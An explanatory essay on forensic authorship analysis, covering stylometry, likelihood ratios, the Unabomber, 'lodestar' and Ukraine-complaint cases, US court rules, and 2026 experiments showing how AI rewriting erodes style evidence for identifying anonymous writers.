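# How AI-drafted text weakens writing style as evidence of who wrote a leak, complaint or witness statement

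## What writing style can show about a document's author

Authorship analysis is the study of a text's language for evidence about its author. Literary and biblical scholars have long practised it. Histories of its forensic use usually begin with the linguist Jan Svartvik, who examined the statements that police officers had taken down from Timothy Evans, who was hanged in Britain in 1950 for murdering his baby daughter. Svartvik found that the incriminating passages differed in grammar from the rest and tended towards police usage. Grant recounts in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* that this work contributed to the public inquiry that led to Evans's posthumous pardon in 1966. Linguists have since examined suicide notes, anonymous letters, text messages and confessions, and journalists and employers make rougher judgments of the same kind about unsigned documents they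 receive.

In all these judgments, the reader assumed that a person had chosen the words. Many people now write with a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that drafts and rephrases text on request. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to learn from the style.

### Four cues in a document

Suppose a newspaper receives an unsigned memo about falsified safety tests at a company, and the editor wants to know who wrote it. The memo's style can help identify the writer only if the editor has other writing by the possible authors.

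Often the writer's position matters more than their name, for example whether they are really an engineer at the company, an analyst or some other insider. Register, the vocabulary and phrasing that go with a kind of work or situation, can be evidence of that position. Local words can serve the same purpose. The linguist Roger Shuy took "devil strip", a regional term for the grass between pavement and road, as a sign that a writer had a history in Akron, Ohio. Such evidence shows that the writer has had contact with a community, but they may not belong to it. Grant cites a study of Twitter in which the wording that picked out men also picked out women whose followers were mostly men. Similarly, someone who has spent years among engineers may write like one without being one.

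Nobody disputes who signed a signed witness statement, but the words may not be the witness's own. Coulthard (2004), in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, describes a 1978 English murder case in which four men went to prison on the confession of one of them, Patrick Molloy. Molloy said that a policeman standing behind him had told him what to say. To support the confession, the police produced a handwritten record of an earlier interview, which Molloy said had never taken place. Every word in the confession also occurred in the interview record. The prosecution argued that this made the confession reliable, because a truthful man tells his story in the same words twice. But people do not repeat themselves word for word. In one experiment that Coulthard cites, participants in a five-minute conversation could soon afterwards recall at best 5 percent of its wording.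 The match therefore suggested that somebody had copied one document from the other, or both from a third.

The remaining cue, effort, is not strictly a matter of style. A thirty-page complaint full of dates and consistent technical detail once took days to write, and few hoaxers would have put in that much work. Economists call this a costly signal. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) explains that signals are often informative because producing them takes knowledge and effort that people have in different amounts, and that generative AI reduces how much of either is needed. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the same disruption on a large online marketplace for freelance work. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that language models improved the letters, particularly those of weaker applicants, and made them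 less informative. This evidence comes from hiring and business pitches, so applying it to leaks is an inference. The mechanism looks the same, though, and a reporter may be unable to interview an anonymous source, whereas a recruiter can interview an applicant.

### Idiolect and how stylometry measures it

Using style to identify an author relies on the idea of an idiolect, the habits of word choice, grammar and punctuation that tend to distinguish one person's writing from another's. Coulthard starts from the position that every native speaker has a distinct version of the language, which shows in their choices. A single choice is rarely strong evidence of who wrote a text, since anybody can write "presumably". But the combination of many ordinary choices, which Coulthard calls co-selection, may be peculiar to one person.

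Coulthard thinks it is misleading to call a person's writing style a linguistic fingerprint. A physical fingerprint contains all the information an examiner needs to identify its owner, while even a very large sample of writing contains only a small part of what its author might write. Disputed documents also tend to be short, and most threatening letters are well under 200 words.

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually by counting. In an invented example, one writer puts, "The lab had changed the results of the test, and the board did not hear of it," and another puts, "They changed our results after testing; nobody told the board." A stylometrist would largely ignore "lab" and "board", which come from the subject, and count function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "and". "The" makes up four of the 17 words in the first sentence and one of the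 ten in the second. "Of" occurs twice in the first and never in the second.

The program can also count character sequences. It slides a window of, say, three characters along the text and records each sequence, including spaces and punctuation. If it ignores capitals, it now finds "the" twice in the second sentence, because "They" contains it. A four-character window finds "test" in both sentences, although "test" and "testing" are different words. The window also picks up the comma before "and" in one sentence and the semicolon in the other, so the counts capture habits of punctuation and word-building that nobody has to specify in advance. Some sequences have no linguistic meaning, which makes them hard to explain to a jury.

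Identifying a writer takes more than two sentences. With a longer text, the analyst can turn the counts into rates and compare whole profiles of them. A widely used measure, Burrows's Delta, calculates how far each common word's rate in a text lies above or below the average for a collection of texts, in units of the word's usual variation. It then averages the differences between the disputed text and each candidate's writing, and a small result means a similar style. Researchers have not settled how much text this needs. *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (2021) found consistent individual style in online texts as short as 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Grant cites work suggesting that standard methods perform poorly below 500 words. The criminal texts that German federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words.

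### Whether a person has one style

The main doubt about idiolect, which predates language models, is that people write differently to a regulator than to a friend, and an editor may then change the text further. The linguist Bernard Bloch, who introduced the term in 1948, allowed for this by limiting an idiolect to one speaker, at one time, addressing one other person. Later writers dropped these restrictions.

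Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, compared 130 newspaper columns each by William Hague and Charles Moore, two British conservatives of similar background who wrote for the same paper. He analysed the columns with stylometry and then with a method for describing registers, the varieties of language people use in different situations. Both analyses separated the two men along nearly identical lines. Grieve concludes that stylometry works mainly because authors write in slightly different registers even when the occasion is the same. He also questions a common defence of using function words such as "of" as evidence, which is that writers choose them unconsciously and so cannot easily disguise them. That may be true of spontaneous speech, but somebody has probably read every function word in a carefully edited text many times.

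*Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, supports part of the doubt about whether each author has a single, stable style. It modelled 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, novels, mailing-list emails and Wikipedia contributions, and estimated from the data how many separate styles each one needed. One style was enough for 21 percent, two to four fitted 61 percent best, and the remaining 18 percent needed five or more. Reddit users who posted in many communities were harder to recognise than those who kept to a few. Authors also drifted from their earlier style, and became much harder to recognise within two years. Some of this may reflect changes of topic, which no method fully separates from style.

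Idiolect remains a usable idea despite these results. The several styles were regular enough that allowing for them improved attribution, and people replying to an email did not shift towards their correspondent's style. Grant adds that a case with two suspects needs only a difference between those two. The findings do weaken any comparison between unlike texts, such as a formal complaint and a suspect's chat messages from five years earlier.

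### From similarity to probability

Analysts ask two kinds of question about who wrote a document. In authorship attribution, they choose the most likely author from a set of candidates. In authorship verification, they decide whether one named person wrote the text. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, further divide attribution into closed-set problems, where the true author is sure to be among the candidates, and open-set problems, where the author may not be and the method must allow for "none of these".

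A closed-set method always picks one of the candidates, even if none of them wrote the document. If four people had access to a file and a fifth secretly copied and leaked it, the method will still pick whichever of the four writes most like the leaker. The investigator, not the linguist, has to show that the list of candidates is complete. Verification is harder because there is no rival candidate for comparison, and Grant points out that there is no principled threshold for how similar two texts must be before they can be attributed to the same author.

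Forensic scientists prefer to express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | this author) / P(evidence | another author)

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "if the text is by". The evidence is the set of style features that the analyst found in the disputed document. The top line is the probability of those features in a text by the suspect, and the bottom line is their probability in a text by somebody else. Similarity alone is therefore not enough to link the suspect to the document. If the suspect and the document share a habit that half the population also has, both probabilities are high and the ratio stays near 1.

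The odds that the suspect wrote the document, after the style evidence is considered, equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. The ratio alone therefore does not give the probability that the suspect wrote it. If fifty people could have written a memo and nothing else distinguishes them, the prior odds on any one of them are 1 to 49. A ratio of 100 turns these into 100 to 49, or about two to one, which leaves about one chance in three that somebody else wrote the memo. If only two people could have written it, the same ratio would give odds of 100 to 1.

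Getting a trustworthy likelihood ratio is the difficult part. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, explain that most methods produce a score that may rank cases correctly even though its size means little. Analysts must calibrate the score, much as a forecaster checks that it rains on 70 percent of the days given a "70 percent" forecast. Calibration requires many pairs of texts whose authorship is known, written in conditions like those of the case, and such texts are scarce for something like a threatening letter. Barlow and colleagues propose a correction that needs no separate calibration step. It beat the standard procedure in about 45 percent of tests on fifteen collections of text, none of which consisted of leaks or formal complaints.

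### Degrees of AI involvement

AI can help write a document in several ways, which weaken different stylistic cues. Grant borrows a division from the scholar Harold Love, who distinguished the person who composes the words, the person who revises them, the person who signs the document, and the writers of earlier texts on which it draws. A language model can compose or revise the words while a human signs the document.

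Grammar correction changes a writer's style less than other kinds of AI drafting help. The model fixes spelling, agreement and punctuation but otherwise leaves the sentences unchanged. This removes some evidence of identity, because habitual errors can be distinctive, and it may hide signs that the writer's first language was not English. Professional vocabulary should survive, and a witness statement corrected this way is still in the witness's own words.

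When an AI model rewrites a person's own draft, it can replace the function words and sentence patterns that stylometry depends on. If it gives everybody's draft much the same phrasing, the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio move closer together and the ratio falls towards 1. Experiments would have to show how far this happens. The facts in a rewritten witness statement may all come from the witness, but the wording no longer shows that they do. The wording also becomes doubtful evidence of the writer's position, since the model may remove a real engineer's jargon or add jargon to the draft of someone who doesn't use any. Evidence of effort is weakened least, because somebody did write a draft, although a reader who sees only the finished text cannot know that.

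In AI ghostwriting, a person supplies notes or instructions and the model composes the text. This makes all four cues less reliable. A few lines of instruction can produce many pages in the register of an engineer or an auditor, so a reader can infer little about the person from the text's length or fluency.

Rewriting tends to weaken the evidence of identity, whereas a successful deliberate imitation of another person creates strong evidence for the wrong author, because it raises the likelihood ratio for somebody who never saw the document. An imitator could also write an invented statement using the supposed witness's turns of phrase, or borrow the register of a real insider, and can do either at length with little effort. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, recommends that analysts treat AI involvement as a competing hypothesis in its own right. In the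 formula, "another author" has to include someone with a model and samples of the suspect's writing.

Real documents will often mix these degrees of AI involvement, with one paragraph corrected by a model and the next written by it from scratch. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) ranks text that humans and models wrote together as the hardest of the four attribution problems it surveys. Mikros describes attempts to estimate what role the model played and how much it influenced the text, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict, and reports that performance is limited on heavily edited text.

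### Authentication and anonymity

Authenticating a document means showing that it is what it is presented as being, not that its contents are true. Authentication is particularly dangerous for an anonymous source, because the features that would convince a reporter that a memo comes from a certain engineer would also convince the engineer's employer. The employer is usually better placed to use them, since it may have years of the engineer's emails and reports in the same genre as the memo, and a list of everyone who had access to the facts, while the reporter may have only one document.

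Much advice to sources is about sending material safely, by using encrypted messages and a clean device and avoiding work accounts. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) points out that this doesn't protect the content, since a well-resourced organisation can pick a writer out of a large group by style without the writer's knowledge. Even a huge pool of candidates gives limited protection. Grant reports a search by Kredens and colleagues through forum posts by 114,000 authors. Starting from a single anonymous post, the search placed other writing by the same person among its top thirty results 48 percent of the time, rising to 90 percent when it started from fifty posts. With 588,000 authors, the figures fell to 19 and 45 percent. Language models may make such searches easier to run. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) presents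 an automated agent that combines stylometric measurements with a language model's reasoning to identify likely authors. The agent can also advise writers on how to make a text harder to trace to them.

A source whose employer could identify them by comparing writing styles can defend themselves by having AI rewrite the text. But the rewriting weakens a reporter's style comparison as much as the employer's, so a source who hides their style well has to give the reporter some other reason to believe them.

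## Three disputes over authorship before language models

People argued over the style of anonymous documents long before chatbots could draft them. Style helped investigators identify the man who wrote the Unabomber's 35,000-word essay. In 2018, readers tried to identify the writer of an unsigned newspaper article from one unusual word and picked the wrong man. The dispute over the 2019 Ukraine complaint was more about the writer's profession, and whether lawyers had written the complaint, than about the writer's name.

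### The Unabomber manifesto

Between 1978 and 1995 a man known as the Unabomber killed three people in the United States and injured more than twenty. He built his bombs from scrap and left little physical evidence. In 1995 he sent out a long essay on the ills of modern society. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) recounts that the bureau's director, Louis Freeh, and the attorney general, Janet Reno, approved publishing the essay in the hope that a reader would recognise the author. Terry Turchie of the FBI reasoned that the writer had probably held such passionate beliefs all his life, so somebody would know them. HSToday's *How the Unabomber's Writings Helped Lead Investigators to His Door* reports that a colleague of Turchie's hoped someone would notice the British spelling "analyse".

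Linda Patrik showed the essay to her husband, David Kaczynski, and asked whether his brother Ted could have written it. David doubted it at first. He changed his mind when he noticed expressions he remembered Ted using, such as "cool-headed logicians", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *How the Unabomber's unique linguistic fingerprints led to his capture* (2023).

That sort of recognition is weak evidence on its own. Thousands of people suggested suspects after the essay appeared, and nearly all of them must have been wrong. David's tip stood out partly because his brother's life fitted what agents already believed about the bomber, that he had grown up in Chicago and later lived around Salt Lake City and San Francisco. Ted Kaczynski had grown up in Chicago, taught mathematics at Berkeley and spent time in Salt Lake City before moving to a cabin in Montana. The family had also kept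 his writing, including a 23-page essay from 1971.

With those papers the FBI could compare texts instead of relying on a brother's memory. Agents numbered the family's papers with the prefix T, for Ted, and the bomber's letters and manifesto with U, then set matching passages side by side. Their chart, which became public as the FBI's *A Text Comparison of the 'T' (Ted) Documents and the 'U' (Unabom)* (2021), runs to more than forty pages. Among the more striking matches, both sets use the British spellings "instalment" and "wilfully" along with the American "gotten", and both describe something as "thoroughly contemptible". Kaczynski also wrote "We can't eat our cake and have it too", and the manifesto has the same reversal of the usual "have your cake and eat it too".

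Much of the chart is far weaker evidence. The agents paired some passages because both contained "stuff", "damn" or "a long series". They paired others because both writers worried about genetic engineering or resented large organisations, which is evidence of shared opinions more than shared style. The chart also has no column for how often other people wrote these things, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from it.

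Mikros cites twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", that linked the manifesto to Kaczynski's known writings. Coulthard recounts that a linguist working for the defence dismissed such overlaps on the grounds that anyone can use any word at any time. FBI analysts then searched the web of the day and found about three million documents containing at least one of the twelve items. Only 69 contained all twelve, and all 69 were copies of the manifesto. This is good evidence against the claim that shared common words mean nothing, but it overstates the case against Kaczynski, because a 35,000-word essay has many more chances to include all twelve items than an ordinary web page does. A fairer test would have used essays of similar length by other people who wrote about technology and freedom.

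The comparison mattered most in the application to search the cabin. Turchie told Court TV, in *Idaho man reflects on time with FBI tracking down the Unabomber*, that most of the Justice Department's lawyers were sceptical. He remembered them objecting, "You've got a name and words, and you want to search somebody's place?" Agents eventually applied with a 104-page affidavit that, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Unabomber Case Files Trace Trail That Led to Kaczynski*, presented the shared spellings and the reversed proverb alongside several other kinds of evidence. DNA in saliva from Kaczynski's family correspondence probably matched DNA from a stamp on one copy of the manifesto. His family had sent him nearly $17,000 over the years, and some of the cheques had arrived shortly before bombings. One of his old essays described a high school classmate blowing up a mixture of chemicals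 that Kaczynski had supplied.

After the arrest, Kaczynski's lawyers asked Judge Garland Burrell to throw out everything found in the cabin. Their main arguments, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Defense Asks Judge to Bar Evidence in Unabomber Case*, were about parts of the affidavit other than the language comparison. They said that agents had left out DNA tests excluding Kaczynski as the source of material on two of the bomber's letters. They also said that bank records put him in Montana on the day of a Sacramento bombing and that he did not match an eyewitness's description. Kaczynski's mother and brother stated that agents had mischaracterised their remarks. Burrell refused the request. The Spokesman-Review's *Kaczynski Loses Bid To Suppress Evidence* quotes his finding that the affidavit gave a substantial basis for "a fair probability" of finding evidence in the cabin. That standard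 is much lower than proof of guilt, and Burrell applied it to the affidavit as a whole, so his ruling did not decide whether the language comparison alone could have justified a search.

The search of the cabin confirmed the inference. Agents found a live bomb, bomb components and 40,000 handwritten journal pages, some of them describing the crimes. They also found the manifesto's original manuscript and the typewriter used for it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Defense's Options in the Unabom Case*. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in January 1998, so no jury had to weigh the stylistic evidence.

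The bomber put a secret nine-digit number on his letters to prove that they came from him. The Seattle Times' *FBI Finds Unabomber Code* (1996) reports that investigators found the same number on a letter in his cabin. An official quoted in the Deseret News' *Typewriter may be tied to manifesto* believed that he had also deliberately used one typewriter so that the authorities would know his communications were authentic. The number let the FBI connect a new letter to earlier ones, but the writing style of his 35,000-word manifesto revealed who he was.

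### The "lodestar" op-ed

On 5 September 2018 the New York Times published an unsigned opinion article titled "I Am Part of the Resistance Inside the Trump Administration", describing the author only as a senior official. The article called the late senator John McCain "a lodestar for restoring honor to public life". Readers on Twitter soon pointed out that Vice President Mike Pence often used the word "lodestar", and television programmes ran clips of him saying it in one speech after another.

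There was little other evidence against Pence. His office denied that he had written the article, and he offered to take a lie-detector test. In October 2020 Miles Taylor, who had been a senior aide to the homeland security secretary when the article appeared, announced that he had written it. Taylor had denied this to CNN two months earlier, so his word alone might not have settled the matter, but the Times confirmed it.

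Readers had some reason to suspect Pence, because "lodestar" is rare in everyday English and he used it often. But the article came from political circles, where the word is less rare in speeches and policy essays. For a fair comparison, readers would have needed to ask how many people in those circles might use it once. Pence's speeches were also doubtful samples of his personal style, because vice presidents have speechwriters. A word that recurs in their speeches may be a habit of the staff, or one that colleagues pick up.

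Readers also treated an open-set problem as a closed one, assuming the author was among the famous officials they thought of first, whose speeches anyone could search. Few people outside Washington had heard of Taylor, and he had much less public writing to compare. The editors at the Times avoided this problem. They said at the time that they had established the author's identity through a trusted intermediary, some background checking and direct contact with the author.

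### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint that President Trump was using his office to solicit foreign interference in the 2020 election. It centred on a July phone call in which Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The House Intelligence Committee made the complaint public on 26 September.

The writer opened the complaint with the central allegation, grouped the details under headings, cited the whistleblower statute and admitted not having witnessed most of the events. Reporters at the New York Times thought it suggested that the writer had trained as an analyst, knew Ukrainian politics well and knew some law. Jane Rosenzweig, who directed Harvard's college writing centre, wrote in the same newspaper that the complaint was a model of good writing for students.

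Trump's defenders drew a different conclusion from the same polish. Fred Fleitz, a former CIA analyst who had served on Trump's National Security Council staff, wrote in the New York Post that the complaint was too polished for a typical whistleblower and that its author probably had outside help. Jay Sekulow, one of the president's lawyers, said that a law firm had written it. Trump suggested that Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman of the committee, had probably helped.

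The inference about profession seems to have been correct. The New York Times, citing people who knew the officer's identity, reported that the whistleblower worked for the CIA and had spent time on assignment at the White House. The government has never officially named the person. The whistleblower's lawyers said that neither they nor anyone in Congress had contributed to the complaint or reviewed it before it went to the inspector general. The officer had approached a committee aide beforehand, which added to the suspicion of help, but the aide reportedly advised the officer to find a lawyer and file a complaint through the proper channel. The lawyers had an interest in denying a role, and no drafts have become public that would settle the question, but the public evidence still favours the officer as sole author.

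Style could not have shown which explanation was right, because intelligence analysts and lawyers both learn to put the main point first, to separate what they know from what others told them, and to cite sources. A lawyer's help also would not have made the allegations false. The day before the complaint came out, the White House had released its own record of the call, which showed Trump asking for an investigation of Biden.

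### Borrowed, edited and planted words

In all three cases, somebody could reasonably suspect that the words misrepresented the writer. Months before the "lodestar" article, Axios published an account of leaking in the Trump White House. In it, one official described studying colleagues' idioms and using them with reporters to throw suspicion onto others. Some readers therefore wondered at once whether the article's author had planted "lodestar" to implicate Pence. Readers can't distinguish a planted word from a habitual one by looking at it, and a well-known habit is easier to copy.

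The Unabomber also used disguises. He wrote as "we", as though he belonged to a group, and in one of the letters on the FBI's chart he posed as someone writing a dissertation on the behavioral sciences. Other criminals have tried to sound like a particular person. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) cites the case of a murderer who copied his dead wife's use of semicolons.

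Kaczynski's disguises failed because he had written so much. A false biography or a plural pronoun does little to hide spellings and turns of phrase across a book's worth of text, and his family held decades of private letters that no editor or speechwriter had touched. Anyone wanting to frame him would have needed access to those letters and a lot of patience. The author of a short article has far less text to disguise, and a newspaper's editors will usually have changed some of the wording.

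### How American courts treat evidence of style

A US federal judge decides separately whether jurors may see a document presented as the work of a particular person and whether an expert may tell them who wrote it. Allowing the expert testimony is much harder to justify.

To authenticate a document under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the document is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(4) allows that evidence to come from the document's contents, "internal patterns, or other distinctive characteristics", considered together with the circumstances. According to the committee note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), a letter may be authenticated because it contains facts that only one person would know, or because it answers an earlier letter whose origin is established, and language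 patterns may indicate authenticity "or its opposite". The Unabomber's nine-digit number fits the first example well, since few people besides him and the investigators knew it. A judge may still exclude an authenticated document for another reason, such as the rule against hearsay.

Jurors can compare styles without an expert's help. In *United States v. Clifford* (1982), federal prosecutors in the Western District of Pennsylvania wanted to use a defendant's ordinary letters to show that he had also written threatening ones, citing similarities in spelling, abbreviation, syntax and paragraphing. The trial judge excluded the letters, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1983. The government had consulted a linguist but chose not to call him as a witness, acknowledging that analysts then used his method only to guide investigations.

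An expert has to satisfy Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Under *Daubert*, a judge flexibly weighs whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. In 1999 the court extended the judge's duty to screen scientific testimony to technical and practical expertise. Authorship analysis has most trouble with the error rate, because experts who read closely for odd features have seldom tested their methods on texts of known authorship.

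In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, prosecutors charged Roy Van Wyk with making threatening communications. They wanted James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber case, to tell the jury that Van Wyk had written the anonymous letters. Fitzgerald had no degree in linguistics at the time. He read the 22 letters to form a general impression, marked punctuation, spelling, threats and interesting phrases in different colours, and charted the oddities. He used no statistics. Two other law enforcement officers reviewed his results, but nobody outside the FBI did.

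Judge William Bassler accepted that Fitzgerald had enough experience to testify about texts, but did not let him say who had written the anonymous letters. Fitzgerald could only point out similarities between the letters and Van Wyk's known writing, and tell jurors how common or unusual he had found a given feature. Nobody had been able to give Bassler an error rate for the method or say how much writing an expert needed. Bassler also worried that jurors would give an FBI agent's opinion more weight than the method deserved.

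Bassler also excluded testimony in which Fitzgerald had relied partly on Van Wyk's history and on facts about the women who received the letters. Bassler considered this circular because it assumed Van Wyk was the aggressor in order to show that he wrote the letters, when the jury was supposed to use the authorship to decide whether he was the aggressor. A reporter who already suspects somebody can easily reason the same way about a leaked memo.

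The compromise in *Van Wyk* is sensible but not entirely consistent. Jurors can see for themselves that two letters share a misspelling, but they need help judging how common the mistake is. Bassler let Fitzgerald rely on personal experience for this, although nobody had measured how reliable that experience was.

Fitzgerald met the same limit ten years later in *United States v. Zajac* (2010), a case in the federal district court in Utah about letters connected with bombings in Illinois and Salt Lake City. By then he had a master's degree in linguistics and had worked on thousands of cases. He compared three one-page letters and concluded, "with a likelihood bordering on certainty", that one person had written them all. He relied partly on the use of an asterisk to mark a footnote in two of the letters, which he said was very rare in an FBI database of more than 2,500 threatening messages.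 Judge Clark Waddoups replied that he had almost no information about how the database was compiled and no reason to think that it represented ordinary usage.

The defence called William Eggington, a linguistics professor, who said that Fitzgerald had collected similarities and ignored differences. For example, one letter used "we" and the other two used "I". Eggington also cited research that the linguist Carole Chaski had begun in response to *Van Wyk*. She had tested which features of writing reliably distinguished authors and found that an analyst needed at least five documents to identify an author. Waddoups thought this minimum did not apply to testimony that only pointed out similarities. He let Fitzgerald describe the similarities between two of the letters, which shared seven phrases, but excluded his testimony about the third letter and his conclusion about authorship.

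Chaski's own work belongs to a computational branch of the field that tries to supply the missing error rates. Judges have not treated all authorship methods alike, and she describes courts admitting, partly admitting and excluding such evidence. The rules have changed little. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) lists no amendment to Rule 901 between its rewording in 2011 and December 2024. A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made explicit that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable, a burden Bassler and Waddoups had already applied.

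Software had already begun to complicate the evidence in *Zajac*. Fitzgerald found no misspellings in the three letters, only "loose" for "lose" in one and "to" for "too" in another. Waddoups observed that Fitzgerald had not addressed whether the writer had used a spell-checker. A simple spell-checker would have missed both mistakes, since "loose" and "to" are real words, but corrected any misspellings that might have distinguished one writer from another.

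## Experiments on what AI rewriting removes and what still identifies the writer

A language model asked to make a message clearer changes far more of it than a spell-checker does. In 2026 researchers measured how well software could still recognise writers after such rewriting, and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the topic.

### Matching writers before and after rewriting

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested whether software could still tell who wrote a text after a language model had rewritten it. The original texts were written before chatbots existed and averaged 190 words. They were personal blog posts by 50 people, emails by 20 people at the energy company Enron, and Reuters news stories by 25 journalists.

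Two attribution programs learned each person's style from other texts that person had written. One, a conventional stylometric program, counted words and short character sequences. The other, LUAR, is a neural network trained to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by one author get similar lists. It averages the lists for each person's known writing and assigns a disputed text to the person whose average is closest. To check that LUAR responds to style and not just to subject, Malik and Awan shuffled the words. LUAR's accuracy fell from 71 to 20.5 percent, while that of a program that works mainly on meaning fell only from 38.5 to 36 percent.

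The main rewriting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. Under the "heavy" instruction, it rewrote each text for clarity and professionalism. The table shows the share of texts that each program then assigned to the right author.

| Texts | Right by chance | Stylometric program, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 2% | 81% to 42.5% | 81.5% to 15% |
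| Enron email | 5% | 94% to 65% | 71% to 19% |
| Reuters news | 4% | 91% to 81% | 71% to 70% |

LUAR lost 66.5 percentage points on the blogs and 52.5 on the email, but only 1.0 on the news stories, a change that is not statistically significant. Each Reuters journalist covered a fixed beat, so the topic still identified the author. Rewriting did weaken the evidence from the journalists' style, since a comparison based only on function words did noticeably worse afterward. A leaked memo may resemble the news stories more than the blogs. If only one team at a company runs a certain safety test, a memo about that test points to the team whatever its wording.

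The two programs were equally accurate on the blogs before rewriting, but the stylometric one kept far more of its accuracy afterward, probably because it also counts topic words. Some of the accuracy on email came from signatures. When Malik and Awan removed sign-off names and quoted text, LUAR's accuracy before rewriting was 58 percent instead of 71, and rewriting still lowered it by 39 points.

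Correcting only grammar and spelling had a much smaller effect. The stylometric program's score fell by 5 points on the blogs and an insignificant 3.7 on the email. Malik and Awan also tried a grammar corrector that does not generate new text. LUAR's score fell by 15 points, so even correction removes some evidence. Asking the model to improve the writing while keeping the author's voice helped the stylometric program, but still removed most of what LUAR had relied on.

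Having more messages from each writer helps an investigator only up to a point if AI has rewritten them. In a test with 20 of the bloggers, LUAR identified everyone once it had eight original messages from each. With rewritten messages, its accuracy levelled off at about 50 percent. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time, so a source in a team of 20 could still be at real risk of being identified.

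Malik and Awan warn of "double erasure", in which a text reveals neither its human author nor the use of AI. They cite earlier research for the claim that rewritten text can escape AI detectors. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) supports this claim. It found that stylometric features separate AI-edited text much less well from human writing than from fully AI-generated text. But newer detectors may catch most AI-edited text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI wording in 81 percent of texts where a model had written up or polished a person's ideas.

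### What a match is worth after rewriting

The blog results can be turned into likelihood ratios. The following is an illustration and not a method for a real case. Suppose that one of the 50 bloggers wrote an anonymous post, that all 50 are equally likely, and that LUAR names a blogger called Anna. If Anna wrote the post, LUAR had an 81.5 percent chance of naming her. If somebody else wrote it, LUAR had an 18.5 percent chance of making a mistake, and Anna was one of 49 people it could have named by mistake. Assuming that its errors fall evenly on all of them:

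LR before rewriting = 0.815 / (0.185 / 49) ≈ 216

LR after rewriting = 0.15 / (0.85 / 49) ≈ 9

With 50 equally likely authors, the odds on Anna start at 1 to 49. A match on the original post raises them to more than 4 to 1 in favour, while a match on the rewritten post leaves them at nearly 6 to 1 against. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to Anna and one colleague, the match on the rewritten post would give odds of almost 9 to 1 that Anna wrote it. An employer might well act on those odds, although doing so would be a mistake about one time in ten.

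LUAR probably names some bloggers wrongly more often than others. Rewriting makes everyone's texts more alike, so LUAR may assign many of them to the few bloggers who already write rather like the assistant. A match to one of those bloggers would be worth less than 9, and a match to someone with an unusual style could be worth more. The calculation also assumes that the real author is on the list, and Malik and Awan call their accuracy figures an upper bound for this reason.

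### Attribution systems that expect rewriting

These results don't seem to depend on using a small, clumsy rewriting model. When Malik and Awan used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash instead, LUAR lost 58.5 and 60.5 points on the blogs and a little over 50 on the email. The small number of authors is a bigger limitation, since a company may have thousands of employees. With more candidates, accuracy would presumably be lower both before and after rewriting.

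The attribution programs were also at a disadvantage because they had been trained only on each author's original texts. An investigator who suspected that a leaker had used an AI assistant could avoid this by running every suspect's known emails through a similar assistant and comparing the disputed memo with the results.

*TAROT* (2024) tested software for hiding authorship on film reviews. A classifier trained on original reviews named the right author for nearly all other originals, and for about two thirds of the reviews that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. Retraining the classifier on altered text worked well against programs that only swap words for synonyms, but much less well against programs that write new sentences. GPT-3.5 was a partial exception, because a classifier trained on an even mixture of original and rewritten reviews recovered some accuracy against it. This exception matters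 because most people would ask a general chatbot to do the rewriting. The test used ten authors with a thousand reviews each and a model that is now very old, so it doesn't show how much an investigator could recover today.

Another approach is to try to undo the rewriting. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) trained a model to reconstruct the original wording of paraphrased Reddit comments. When GPT-4 had done the paraphrasing, the reconstructions scored 41 out of 100 on a standard measure of word sequences shared with the originals, compared with 21 for the paraphrases themselves. General language models could not undo even their own paraphrases when asked to.

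A reconstruction that scores 41 still differs considerably from the original text. The model also made 100 attempts at each comment, and an investigator without the original would not know which attempt came closest. Worse, a reconstruction fills gaps with wording that people in general are likely to use, so the habits that distinguish one writer from others are the hardest to recover. A court should therefore be very wary of a "recovered" draft.

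### What rewriting does to a first-person account

People read the wording of a witness statement as evidence of how the witness saw things. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) examined how AI rewriting affects this kind of evidence, using 300 personal stories that included transcribed oral histories and Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three different instructions.

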